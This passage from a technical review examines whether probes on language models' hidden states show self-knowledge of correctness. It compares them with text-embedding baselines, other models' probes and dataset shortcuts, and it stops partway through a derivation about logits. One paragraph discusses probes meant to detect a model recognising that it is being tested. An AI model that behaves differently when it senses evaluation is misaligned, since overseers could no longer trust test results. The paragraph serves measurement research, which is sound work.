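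The similarity comes from training on pairs of texts that belong together, such as two versions of one question or a question and its answer. The recipe on Hugging Face's *Sentence Transformers* page takes 1,024 pairs at a time, computes the similarity of every possible pairing, and adjusts the model so that the true pairs score higher than the rest. Two versions of a question may share few words, so the model has to pick up topic and meaning as well as wording. A widely used embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has only 22.7 million parameters and produces vectors of 384 numbers, according to Qualcomm's *MiniLM-v2* page.

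Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, trained classifiers to predict which questions a language model would answer correctly. The classifiers used OpenAI's embeddings, word frequencies, or averages of fixed vectors for single words. The OpenAI embeddings gave the best predictions most often, but they have 3,072 dimensions and come from a commercial model, so the result doesn't show how much a small embedding model would improve on word frequencies. *PredictaBoard* (2025) offers similar text-only classifiers as standard baselines for 41 language models.

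Much of what such classifiers learn applies to more than one language model. Pacchiardi and colleagues also trained a classifier on older models' results and gave it a new model's results on just 100 questions as extra input. On familiar kinds of questions, it did almost as well as a classifier trained on thousands of the new model's own graded answers. But all the classifiers did much worse when the test questions came from kinds of datasets missing from training, such as arithmetic. The researchers suspect that language models are inherently hard to predict on unfamiliar tasks. Or the classifiers may have learned facts like "questions in this dataset are easy", which are useless for a new dataset.

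### Subtracting the text score

Seo and colleagues turned the embedding baseline into a measure of how far such facts can take a predictor. They call it the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. The researchers train two classifiers on the same labels, which record whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each question correctly. One is a probe on Llama's hidden state before it answers, here a small neural network with two hidden layers of 100 and 30 units. The other is a network of the same shape that gets only an embedding of the question from sBERT, a small sentence-embedding model. The second network's test score is the AQE, and subtracting it gives their estimate of Llama's awareness of its own knowledge:

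model-side contribution ≈ score of the probe − AQE

The score can be accuracy or AUROC. These are the AUROCs of the text classifier when it predicts Llama-3-8B's correctness:

| Question set | What it asks | AQE |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Single facts from templates, such as a person's field of work | 0.826 |
| HotpotQA | Facts that usually take two steps to find | 0.701 |
| Explain | An explanation of a named person, book or event | 0.694 |
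| HaluEval | Short factual questions | 0.684 |
| SimpleQuestions | Single facts, often with many valid answers | 0.681 |
| Mintaka | Trivia with detailed conditions | 0.667 |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.684 for HotpotQA.) All six scores are well above chance. A published AUROC of 0.80 on one of these sets could therefore be due in large part to the questions.

### Where the text score comes from

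Some shortcuts come from incomplete answer keys. In ParaRel, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If Llama answers "mathematics", the grader marks it wrong. Many questions of this form have the same problem, so a classifier can score well by exploiting this flaw in the answer key and predicting "wrong" whenever a prompt is about somebody's field of work. Mintaka largely avoids the problem by adding conditions to its questions until only one answer fits. For example, the answer to one question is the director of *Goodfellas* who studied film at New York University.

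A question's domain can also serve as a shortcut. Llama's success rate on ParaRel varies greatly between domains and is often close to 0 or 1, so a classifier can make a good guess at whether Llama will answer correctly from the domain alone. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model that is weak on history but knows about Abraham Lincoln, an exception that such a classifier would miss.

The type of question also helps predict whether a model will answer correctly. Random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right and almost no open-ended ones. On Mintaka, Llama-3-8B correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions, 55% of questions asking for a person, place or other entity, and 40% of those asking for a number. Models also tend to get questions wrong when the answer changes over time, as with Barack Obama's age.

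A question's wording can even reveal its answer. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024), simple classifiers given only words and short word sequences predicted the right answers to some reasoning benchmarks. The paper also found moderate evidence that models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer were more often right on the items these classifiers got right. A text classifier could learn to recognize such items and predict that a model will succeed on them.

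An incomplete answer key is always a defect, because the classifier learns to predict grading errors. Whether the other patterns are defects depends on the purpose. If a model is weak on history, a low score for history questions is correct and useful. *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?* applies this principle in HalluciBot, a tool that reads only the query and estimates how likely it is to produce a false answer, without running a language model. Such a tool works as long as new questions resemble the training questions. The same score is a shortcut when researchers cite it as evidence that a model can assess its own knowledge.

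Seo and colleagues raise a related objection to SelfAware, a 2023 question set for measuring self-knowledge. The model must separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" This question is labeled "unanswerable" for a model with 1 billion parameters, a model with 70 billion, and a human expert on mountains. Since the labels don't depend on who is answering, the task requires only reading comprehension. The objection is sound for any claim about knowledge of one's own memory, but SelfAware can still be used to test whether a model recognizes questions that have no factual answer.

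### What remains without the shortcuts

To reduce the shortcuts, Seo and colleagues removed yes-or-no questions and questions that ask for a choice between two options from HotpotQA, and removed yes-or-no and numerical questions from Mintaka. They also held out domains, so that no test domain appeared in training. For ParaRel, the classifiers were trained on 15 domains and tested on 16 others. For Mintaka, they were trained on books, movies, music and sports, and tested on geography, politics, video games and history. Explain uses the same split as Mintaka.

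The table gives the share of the probe's performance above chance that the text classifier reaches alone, for the 8B model and for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On the original ParaRel, the probe has an AUROC of 0.888 and the text classifier 0.826, so the share is (0.826 − 0.5) / (0.888 − 0.5), or 84%. The shares in the table are computed before rounding. A dash means that the paper's figures for that case conflict. For the 8B model on the original Mintaka, for example, the listed difference between probe and text doesn't match the listed scores.

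| Question set | 8B text | 8B probe | Text's share | 70B text | 70B probe | Text's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 84% | – | – | – |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 37% | 0.533 | 0.687 | 18% |
| HotpotQA | – | – | – | 0.638 | 0.744 | 56% |
| HotpotQA, no two-way choices | 0.554 | 0.732 | 23% | 0.546 | 0.694 | 23% |
| Mintaka | – | – | – | 0.658 | 0.764 | 60% |
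| Mintaka, no yes/no or numbers | 0.641 | 0.757 | 55% | – | – | – |
| Mintaka, the same and new domains | 0.616 | 0.728 | 51% | 0.588 | 0.710 | 42% |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 56% | 0.677 | 0.837 | 53% |
| Explain, new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 64% | 0.577 | 0.666 | 47% |

The probe scores higher in all 14 comparisons, by 0.06 to 0.18. These margins are large enough that Llama's hidden state very probably contains predictive information that the small embedding lacks. But on the original question sets, the text classifier alone always reaches more than half of the probe's above-chance score.

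Removing shortcuts usually hurts the text classifier more than the probe. Explain is an exception for the 8B model, because the probe loses 0.16 on new domains and the text classifier loses only 0.08. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes on hidden states generalize poorly when the model has to write long answers.

The drops in score on new domains are harder to interpret than the paper suggests. Seo and colleagues attribute the probe's drop from 0.888 to 0.703 on ParaRel mainly to the loss of shortcuts. But the hidden state might also represent whether the model can recall a fact somewhat differently for birthplaces than for employers. A probe trained on one would then miss real model-side information about the other. The low text scores are similarly ambiguous. What the classifier learned about the training domains didn't transfer, but the wording of questions in the new domains may still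 contain plenty of useful information.

Filtering HotpotQA avoids this ambiguity, but the 8B accuracy and AUROC figures are hard to reconcile. The probe has a large lead in AUROC but almost none in accuracy, at 76.3% against 76.0% for the text classifier. Always predicting "wrong" would get 70.9%. To beat that by five points, a classifier must identify a fair number of correct answers with few false alarms, which normally requires an AUROC of at least 0.59, but the paper lists 0.554 for text. At 0.59, text's share would be nearly 40% instead of 23%. The 70B figures are easier to reconcile and also give 23%. The 70B probe ranks the questions better than the text classifier does, but at the cutoff used, both are less accurate than always predicting "wrong" (71.4% for text and 71.9% for the probe, against 73.4%).

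### Is the difference self-awareness?

Seo and colleagues interpret the probe's lead as the contribution of self-awareness. This is valid only if question-side and model-side information are additive, so that removing one leaves the other intact. Suppose a model gets every science question right and every history question wrong. The topic then predicts its success perfectly, and so would a perfect internal record of what the model can recall. Both predictors have an AUROC of 1, so the difference between them is zero even if the hidden state contains that record.

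The paper presents AQE as a special case of Shapley analysis, a method for dividing a joint result among its causes. With two sources of information, a full Shapley value averages what a source contributes alone and what it contributes when added to the other. The subtraction estimates only the second quantity, so it counts any information that both sources share as question-side, which makes it a cautious measure of self-awareness.

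Even as an estimate of that second quantity, it can be wrong. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, a paper on medical prediction, says that the usual way to find out what a new marker adds is to compare a model that has the old markers with one that has both old and new. AQE instead compares a classifier on the embedding with a classifier on the hidden state. The result is right only if the hidden state contains everything in the embedding in a form that is just as easy to learn, which is not always true. On the filtered HotpotQA, Seo and colleagues added confidence scores from the first answer token to the 8B probe, and its accuracy was 0.6 points below that of the text classifier, which, taken literally, would mean that the model's self-awareness is negative.

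They also assume that sBERT is too small to store relevant knowledge. They don't name the version they used, but its 22.7 million parameters match all-MiniLM-L6-v2. According to Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2* page, that model's training data include 73,346 pairs from TriviaQA and 100,231 from Natural Questions, two large sets of factual questions. So if they used this version, it was trained to match questions with their answers. It can't have stored many facts, but its vectors may well separate famous subjects from obscure ones, and Llama is more likely to answer correctly about famous ones. This is only a mild problem, since a subject's fame can affect different models in the same way and so belongs on the question side anyway.

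The opposite error seems more serious. A small embedding model may not capture that a question needs two obscure facts or has ambiguous wording, even though a better model could. The text score is then too low, and the subtraction counts the missed information about the question as self-awareness. Embeddings from much larger models would make a stricter baseline.

Finally, AUROC gains are hard to compare between question sets because equal gains don't represent equal amounts of information. The probe's lead on ParaRel grows from 0.062 to 0.128 when the test domains are new, and Seo and colleagues infer from such increases that probes use model-side information more once shortcuts are gone. In simulations of medical risk models, however, *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012) found that a new predictor improved accuracy less when the existing model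 was already accurate. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* likewise notes that a useful marker may barely raise AUROC when the baseline is high.

A textbook model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the text and the model-side information each produce a score, the two scores are independent, and each follows a normal curve of the same width for right and wrong answers. An AUROC can then be written as Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and for the best combination of the two scores the squares of z add up:

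z²(both) = z²(text) + z²(model)

On the original ParaRel, the text's AUROC of 0.826 corresponds to z = 0.94 and the probe's 0.888 to z = 1.21. The model-side score then has z = √(1.21² − 0.94²), or about 0.77, and would have an AUROC of 0.78 alone. On the new domains, the same calculation gives 0.69. Under these assumptions, the model-side signal is stronger on the original ParaRel, even though subtracting the text's AUROC from the probe's gives a smaller lead there.

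The same caution applies to the percentages in the table. In this model, text alone reaches 84% of the probe's above-chance score on ParaRel, but the model-side signal alone would reach 72%. A high share for text therefore means that most of the published score is available without the hidden state, though the hidden state may still contain a lot about the model.

### When the label is the dataset

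Domain shortcuts become extreme when researchers combine several datasets and each label comes from only one of them. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examined such a case with Qwen3-14B. It labeled problems by type of reasoning, not by whether the model solved them: 250 logic problems from LogiQA 2.0 as deduction, 250 science questions from ARC-Challenge as induction, and 250 items from αNLI, which asks for the better explanation of two observations, as abduction. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last input token identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

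The probe was almost certain to succeed because the datasets differ in topic, style and format. LogiQA and ARC questions have four answer options, and αNLI items have two. Sahoo and colleagues removed format much as Di Cicco removed length, by subtracting from each hidden state the part that could be predicted from the dataset's identity, the number of options and the length of the response. A new probe on the residuals had an accuracy of about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance. They conclude that the separation was entirely due to format.

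That conclusion is too strong. Every deduction problem comes from LogiQA and every LogiQA problem is labeled deduction, so removing the dataset's identity also removes the label. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model had a perfect internal code for deduction. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations section that this step may remove real signal, and they leave a milder version for later work. Another of their controls appears to contain an error. They report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier that sees only the number of options. But only αNLI problems have two options, so the classifier should get all of those right and half of the rest, or 66.7%. The study does show that this design can't distinguish a code for reasoning from a code for the dataset.

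Their data also show that when datasets are pooled, the dataset a question comes from partly predicts whether the model answers it correctly. Qwen3-14B answered 73.2% of the LogiQA questions correctly, 93.6% of ARC and 91.2% of αNLI. Scoring each question only by its dataset's rate would give an AUROC of 0.69. In an exploratory test, Sahoo and colleagues found that probes predicted the model's failures about as well as its output confidence did, but they didn't compare either with this dataset baseline, which takes almost no effort to compute in any study that pools question sets.

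A better remedy is to vary the format independently of the label. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which also differ in format. When Devbunova varied format and context separately, the standard probes mostly followed the format and failed on free-form prompts. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), training on her paired examples, in which format no longer reveals the context, did recover a genuine signal. Sahoo and colleagues' subtraction could not have recovered this signal, because it removes the signal along with the format.

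### When the prompt contains the answer

In some benchmarks, the text alone is even more informative. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 ways of detecting false answers on six datasets. Its probes read hidden states at the answer's tokens, so their scores can't be compared with those of probes on the prompt alone. But it also reports that four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a legal set) place both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. A detector can then succeed by using differences in wording between the two.

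TXTEMB measures these differences using the TF-IDF similarity between the false answer and the reference answer. It reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal set, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. It needs the answer key, which no detector has in practice, so it isn't a text-only baseline in the usual sense. A high AUROC shows only that the two answers are worded differently, and a classifier might still be unable to tell which one is false.

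Their rerun of HaluEval is stronger evidence. DRIFT, a probe that compares hidden states across layers, had an AUROC of 0.96 for Llama-3.3-70B on the prepared answers. When the model wrote its own answers instead, the score was 0.62. Part of the fall may have another cause, since false answers that ChatGPT wrote to order are probably easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. In either case, the 0.96 says little about how well the probe would do in use. (The AQE for HaluEval doesn't have this problem, because Seo and colleagues took only the questions and graded Llama's own answers.)

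The other two datasets contain answers that models wrote freely. On RAGTruth, where answers should follow a set of source documents, DRIFT did no better than chance, at 0.47. On HaluBench it reached 0.915, and a simpler probe on a single layer reached 0.911. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as free of the wording problem, and one of their figures puts TXTEMB there at about 0.50. But their main results table lists 0.77, and they use that value to calculate DRIFT's lead. If 0.77 is correct, TXTEMB, which compares only wording, scores 65% as far above chance on HaluBench as DRIFT does.

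## Probes on another model's hidden states

A second language model of similar size is a stricter baseline than a small embedding model because it can probably extract about as much information from a question as the model under study.

Suppose researchers want to predict which questions Llama will answer correctly. They give every question to both Llama and Gemma, save the hidden states, and train one probe on Llama's states (the self-probe) and another on Gemma's (the external probe). Both use Llama's graded answers as labels. Gemma's state may reflect that a question concerns an obscure film or takes three steps of arithmetic, but Gemma's weights contain no record of what Llama memorized. If the external probe predicts Llama's success as well as the self-probe does, the signal in Llama's state need not be specific to Llama.

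Ashuach and colleagues call the self-probe's advantage the premium gap:

premium gap = AUROC of the self-probe − AUROC of the best external probe

The external probe has to be trained on the external model's states, because different models arrange their information differently. In a pilot experiment, *CHORD* (2026) trained error detectors on one 8-billion-parameter model and applied them unchanged to two others whose vectors had the same length, and the detectors' AUROC fell close to chance. This result does not show whether a probe trained on the other models' states could find the same information there.

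### Little advantage on full test sets

Ashuach and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, three models of similar size. Each served both as a target, whose success the probes had to predict, and as an external model for the other two. The embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B served only as an external model. In an additional experiment, they added the larger Qwen-3-32B as both a target and an external model.

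Three of the five question sets test factual recall: Mintaka (about 4,000 questions), TriviaQA (about 10,000) and HotpotQA (about 10,000). The models answered HotpotQA without its supporting documents, so they had to rely on memory. The other two sets, MATH (about 10,000 problems) and GSM1K (about 1,000), test math. The researchers read the hidden state at the question's last token after every fifth layer and the final layer, which gave six or seven probes per model. They report both the average score across these layers and the score from the best layer.

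On the full test sets, only Gemma had a self-probe advantage. With the 32B model included, Gemma's layer-averaged gaps were 0.017 to 0.021 on the three factual sets, all statistically significant. The other targets' gaps ranged from −0.014 to +0.002. With best-layer scores, the only significant gaps were Gemma's on TriviaQA (0.031) and HotpotQA (0.024). On math, no target had a significant advantage.

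Gemma's lead is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because its states were also good at predicting other models' success. In the comparison of the three smaller models, Gemma's states gave the best predictions in seven of nine factual cases. Gemma may represent questions in a form that suits a linear probe. The result for Qwen-3-32B is more surprising, because the best probe on a model less than a third its size predicted Qwen's factual successes slightly better than Qwen's own states did, by 0.006 to 0.014 in layer-averaged AUROC.

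Yet a gap of zero doesn't prove that a model's state lacks information about its own success. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems, so an external probe could predict Llama's success by detecting whether Gemma will succeed. The two probes could score the same even if both states contained a model-specific signal.

Some agreement between models follows from accuracy alone. Two models that are each right 70% of the time, independently, would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of questions (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models are more similar than their accuracy predicts, and that this similarity increases as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that almost all pairs of models agree more often than chance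 even when both are wrong. If models continue to become more similar, external probes should become stronger baselines.

### A small advantage where models disagree

External probes benefit when the two models agree, so Ashuach and colleagues also scored the probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. This disagreement subset varies by model pair, with 805 to 2,320 questions for the factual sets, between 2,500 and 3,000 for MATH, and only 142 to 216 for GSM1K. They still trained the probes on all questions.

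In the comparison of the three smaller models, the self-probe now had a significant advantage in all nine factual cases. Using small neural networks as probes gave the same result as using linear probes. The table shows the gaps when Qwen-3-32B is also available as an external model, which makes the test harder. Asterisks mark gaps significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons.

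| Target model | Layers | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Average | +0.023 | +0.034* | +0.025* | −0.010 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Best | +0.056* | +0.081* | +0.035* | +0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* | −0.011 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Best | +0.065* | +0.030* | +0.042* | −0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average | +0.016 | +0.015* | +0.015* | −0.004 |
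| Qwen2.5-7B | Best | +0.033 | +0.039* | +0.031* | +0.011 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Average | −0.000 | +0.022* | +0.015* | −0.009 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Best | +0.005 | +0.012 | +0.045* | +0.001 |

Nine of the 12 factual gaps are significant when averaged across layers, and nine are significant at the best layer. The paper's text also describes the best-layer gap for Qwen-3-32B on TriviaQA as significant, but the table does not mark it. On MATH, all the gaps are close to zero. On GSM1K, the external probe leads at the best layer by 0.090 to 0.145 for the three smaller models, but with so few questions, none of these differences is significant.

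The best-layer gaps are mostly larger than the layer-averaged gaps because the advantage depends on depth. On factual questions, the gap is near zero or slightly negative in early layers, becomes reliably positive around layers 10 to 15, and grows toward the end of the network. Ashuach and colleagues think that early layers mainly encode the question's wording, which is the same for every model, while later layers reflect what a particular model retrieves from memory. On math, no model has a consistent advantage at any depth.

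The paper's summary puts the factual advantage at "~5%", which is easy to mistake for five points of AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

share = (self − external) / (1 − external)

The gap and this share together give the underlying scores. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the layer-averaged gap of 0.034 is 6.8% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC of 1, so that distance is 0.034 / 0.068 = 0.50. The external probe therefore has an AUROC of 0.50 and the self-probe 0.53. Across the factual sets, the same calculation gives about 0.46 to 0.56 for external probes and 0.48 to 0.57 for self-probes. The self-probe's advantage therefore appears on questions where its own predictions are barely better than guessing, whereas Gemma's self-probe scores about 0.75 on the full TriviaQA set.

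### What the selection does to the external probe

Evaluating only on questions where the models disagree removes the external probe's unfair advantage, but it may also bias the test against that probe. Call the target model A and the external model B. In this subset, B is right exactly when A is wrong. If B's hidden state contains a signal of B's own success, a probe trained on all questions will have learned to use that signal to predict A's success, since the models usually agree. In the subset, the same signal predicts A's failure.

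In an invented example, models A and B agree on 80 of 100 questions. A's hidden state encodes only whether the topic is easy, which anyone could tell from the question. B's hidden state perfectly encodes whether B will succeed.

| Outcome | Questions | A's state: easy topic | B's state: B will succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 30 yes, 10 no | 40 yes |
| Both wrong | 40 | 10 yes, 30 no | 40 no |
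| Only A right | 10 | 5 yes, 5 no | 10 no |
| Only B right | 10 | 5 yes, 5 no | 10 yes |

Each probe predicts that A will succeed when the state it reads contains a "yes". On all 100 questions, the self-probe has an AUROC of 0.70 and the external probe 0.80. On the 20 disagreements, the self-probe drops to 0.50 because easy topics are equally common among the questions A gets right and those it gets wrong. The external probe drops to 0 because it gives a high score to every question A gets wrong and a low score to every question A gets right. The self-probe's AUROC is therefore 0.50 higher on the disagreements, even though A's state contains nothing specific to A.

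Real hidden states contain much weaker signals, and the external probes in the study scored around 0.5, not near 0. But the layer-averaged gaps are only 0.01 to 0.03, so a slight downward bias in the external probe's scores could account for much of them.

The contrast between the factual and MATH results is still good evidence that some model-specific information about factual recall exists. The external probe is handicapped only if B's state contains information about B's success beyond the difficulty that both models share. If no model had such information, both probes would lose their predictive power together and the gap would be about zero, which is roughly what happened on MATH, where the researchers selected the questions in the same way. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because it adds the self-probe's gain from A's signal to the external probe's loss from B's. If the two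 signals are equally strong, the gap is about twice what A's signal contributes.

Ashuach and colleagues are aware that the signal reverses. They did not train probes on the disagreement subset because an external probe could then detect B's success and invert it. In their appendix on distribution shift, they answer a different objection, that disagreements are harder questions and difficulty alone might favor self-probes. They argue that greater difficulty should hurt both probes equally, whereas external probes "degrade substantially" and self-probes keep a lead. But a reversed signal would also hurt the external probe more, so this argument does not rule out a reversal. The two probes also decline by similar amounts. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the scores implied by the tables fall from 0.75 to 0.53 for the self-probe and from 0.73 to 0.50 for the external probe.

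The embedding model could avoid the problem because it doesn't answer questions, so it has no successes or failures for the selection to reverse. But for the same reason it has no disagreement subset of its own, and the researchers compare it with the self-probes on the full test sets. The self-probes have a small advantage on facts and none on math, which fits the disagreement results and doesn't have their flaw. This doesn't establish self-knowledge, because other language models matched the self-probe on the same full sets for two of the three targets, so those models also had whatever the embedding model lacked.

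A fairer test would score all the probes on the questions where A and B disagree, but take the external probe from the embedding model or a third language model, because choosing those questions doesn't force either of them to be wrong when A is right.

Another option is to keep the question fixed and check whether the model that answers it correctly gets the higher score, as Kadavath and colleagues did with two models in 2022. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) made a similar comparison for models that mark objects in images. A linear probe trained on correct answers had an AUROC of 0.834 on ordinary errors, mostly because it detected which items were hard. Its AUROC was only 0.570 across models with item difficulty held fixed.

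### Better readers and longer records

If shared difficulty provides most of the signal, the best predictor of a model's success may be the hidden states of whichever model encodes question difficulty best. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) built a routing system on this idea. They used the prompt-final hidden states of six open models to predict the success of other models, including commercial ones whose states are inaccessible. Probes on Qwen3.5-122B, the best of the six, reached an AUROC of 0.906 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.844 for GPT-5 and 0.798 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

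None of the 11 targets in that group was one of the six readers, so those results include no self-probes. A second group of nine targets included all six readers. Varshney and colleagues report that the Qwen3.5 models consistently predicted a target's success better than the target's own states did. The readers' average scores across the nine targets ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, a spread much larger than any self-probe advantage Ashuach and colleagues found. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between readers. In the first group, Qwen3.5-35B averaged 0.842, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.805.

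The NVIDIA results also affect how to interpret AQE, the embedding score that Seo and colleagues subtract from the probe's score. Across the 11 targets, a network using hidden states from other models averaged 0.856, while the best system using text embeddings averaged 0.804. The network scored about 0.05 higher without any information from inside the target, so a probe can outscore an embedding solely because its hidden states represent the text better.

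These scores come from pooled benchmarks, so recognizing the benchmark probably accounts for part of them. With the second group of targets, the researchers removed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, from the training data and tested on it alone. Neither method predicted well, though the network on hidden states still predicted better, with an AUROC of 0.637 compared with at most 0.554 for the embedding systems.

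Detectors built on larger models also tend to do better once an answer exists. Mrykhin and Malykh trained a detector on each of several models and tested every detector on answers from all the models. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, but the best detector for each model's answers was usually the one built on Qwen3-32B, the largest model. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) also found that probes on larger models did better throughout. Because these detectors read finished answers, the results are weaker evidence about the signal before generation.

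A fine-tuned predictor is more flexible than a linear probe. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained language models to output the probability that a named model would answer a question correctly. They used about 10,000 training questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and about 3,500 test questions. In one setting, the predictor saw only the question, as in P(IK). The table gives its AUROC for three pairs of models.

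| Target | Target predicts itself | Other model predicts it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.719 | 0.751 (Qwen3-8B) | −0.032 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.756 | 0.714 (Qwen2.5-7B) | +0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.737 (Llama 3.1 8B) | −0.007 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.728 | 0.703 (Qwen2.5-7B) | +0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 (Llama 3 70B) | +0.031 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.753 (Qwen2.5-72B) | −0.006 |

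Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. They emphasize accuracy. Llama 3 70B predicted whether its own answers were correct with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama's answers were correct with 78.2% accuracy. But Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate as either model, which makes the AUROCs more informative.

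Some of the differences in the table arise because one model is the better predictor. Qwen3-8B, for example, predicts both targets better than Qwen2.5-7B does. Averaging the two differences within each pair cancels this effect and leaves self-advantages of 0.005, 0.009 and 0.013. The same calculation for the two models that Kadavath and colleagues trained on each other's labels gives 0.013. All four averages are positive, but chance could produce averages this small, since Qwen2.5-7B's score for predicting itself differs by 0.011 between two of the experiments.

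Experiments that train models to predict behavior in words, or to explain it, have had mixed results on whether models have an advantage when the behavior is their own. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage for a model trained on itself, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behavior were more informative than other models' explanations.

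A predictor that is separate from its target can learn from many models at once. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models and compared it with eight copies, each trained on one model's answers. When the input also included the answer to be judged, the shared predictor had an average AUROC of 0.866 on MMLU, against 0.825 for the specialized ones, and it was better for all eight targets. It also predicted Phi-3-mini, whose answers were not in its training data, better than a predictor trained on that model's answers did (0.876 against 0.853).

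The shared predictor had eight times as many training examples as any specialized one, and more examples would help even if every model failed in its own way. Much of its skill also comes from judging answers, since its lead shrank to two percentage points of accuracy when it was given only the question. Still, a test that hid the models' names suggests that most of what it learned was general. Given only the question and the chosen option, its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847. Accuracy fell more, from 78.9% to 76.3%, so the name mattered more for setting the cutoff than for ranking the answers.

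### Recall and truth

A model-specific signal for facts might reflect whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge about the subject. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that this is mainly what hidden states reflect, whether or not the answer is true. For example, a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may use this association to say correctly that he worked there, or wrongly that he was born there.

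To separate the two kinds of error, they gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 a set of 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as one missing a person's city of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, since the model had relied heavily on the subject. Otherwise, they called it unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

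They then trained probes on the last input token's final-layer state to separate correct answers from each kind of error. The table compares the probes' AUROCs with those of subject popularity, measured by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

| Predictor | Llama, unassociated errors | Llama, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
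| Probe | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Subject popularity | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

A count of page views, which uses no language model, comes within 0.06 to 0.08 of the probe's performance on unassociated errors. For these errors, the probe may largely be detecting that the subject is obscure, and a probe on another model's state could detect that equally well. Ashuach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reduced each question to its names and nouns. Probes on the hidden states from these fragments kept 54% of the original above-chance performance on Mintaka and about 75% on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. On GSM1K, where names and objects are poor indicators of a problem's difficulty, the AUROC fell to about 0.49.

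Associated errors are harder to detect, partly because of how they are defined. The cutoff selects errors that depend on the subject even more than the average correct answer does, so they must resemble correct answers to some extent. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention measurements, but they point out that correct answers and associated errors also respond similarly when the subject's representation or the last token's state is disturbed, and they did not use these tests to sort the errors.

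The probes also do better than chance on associated errors, while popularity does not. This rules out the strongest version of the argument, that the state contains nothing about correctness beyond recall and popularity. The extra signal could still come from the question, because some kinds of facts are harder than others. For example, a birthplace may be easier to get wrong than a capital city. A classifier given only the type of fact would test this, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

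Recall can also explain why self-probes have only a small advantage. Models differ in which facts they have stored, but almost every model has stored facts about famous subjects and few have stored facts about obscure ones. The states of different models would then carry similar signals for most questions and differ mainly on facts that only one of them learned. A model's own state gives little warning when the model recalls the wrong fact. Associated errors made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of its answers about the least popular, so they are most common on the subjects that users probably ask about most.

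## First-token probabilities and entropy

The baselines so far use information from outside the model under study, but the model's own output probabilities can also serve as a baseline. After processing the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible first token of its answer. It may be more likely to answer correctly when one token gets nearly all the probability than when twenty tokens share it. These probabilities come from the same pass over the prompt that the probe uses, and ranking questions by them requires no graded answers, so a probe that doesn't predict better than they do has little practical use.

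### What a linear probe can compute from the logits

Let h be the final-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt, after the model has rescaled it to a standard size. The model stores a fixed vector u_i for each token i in its vocabulary, and the token's raw score, called its logit, is

z_i = u_i · h

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …)

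Each logit is linear in h, so any weighted sum of logits is too:

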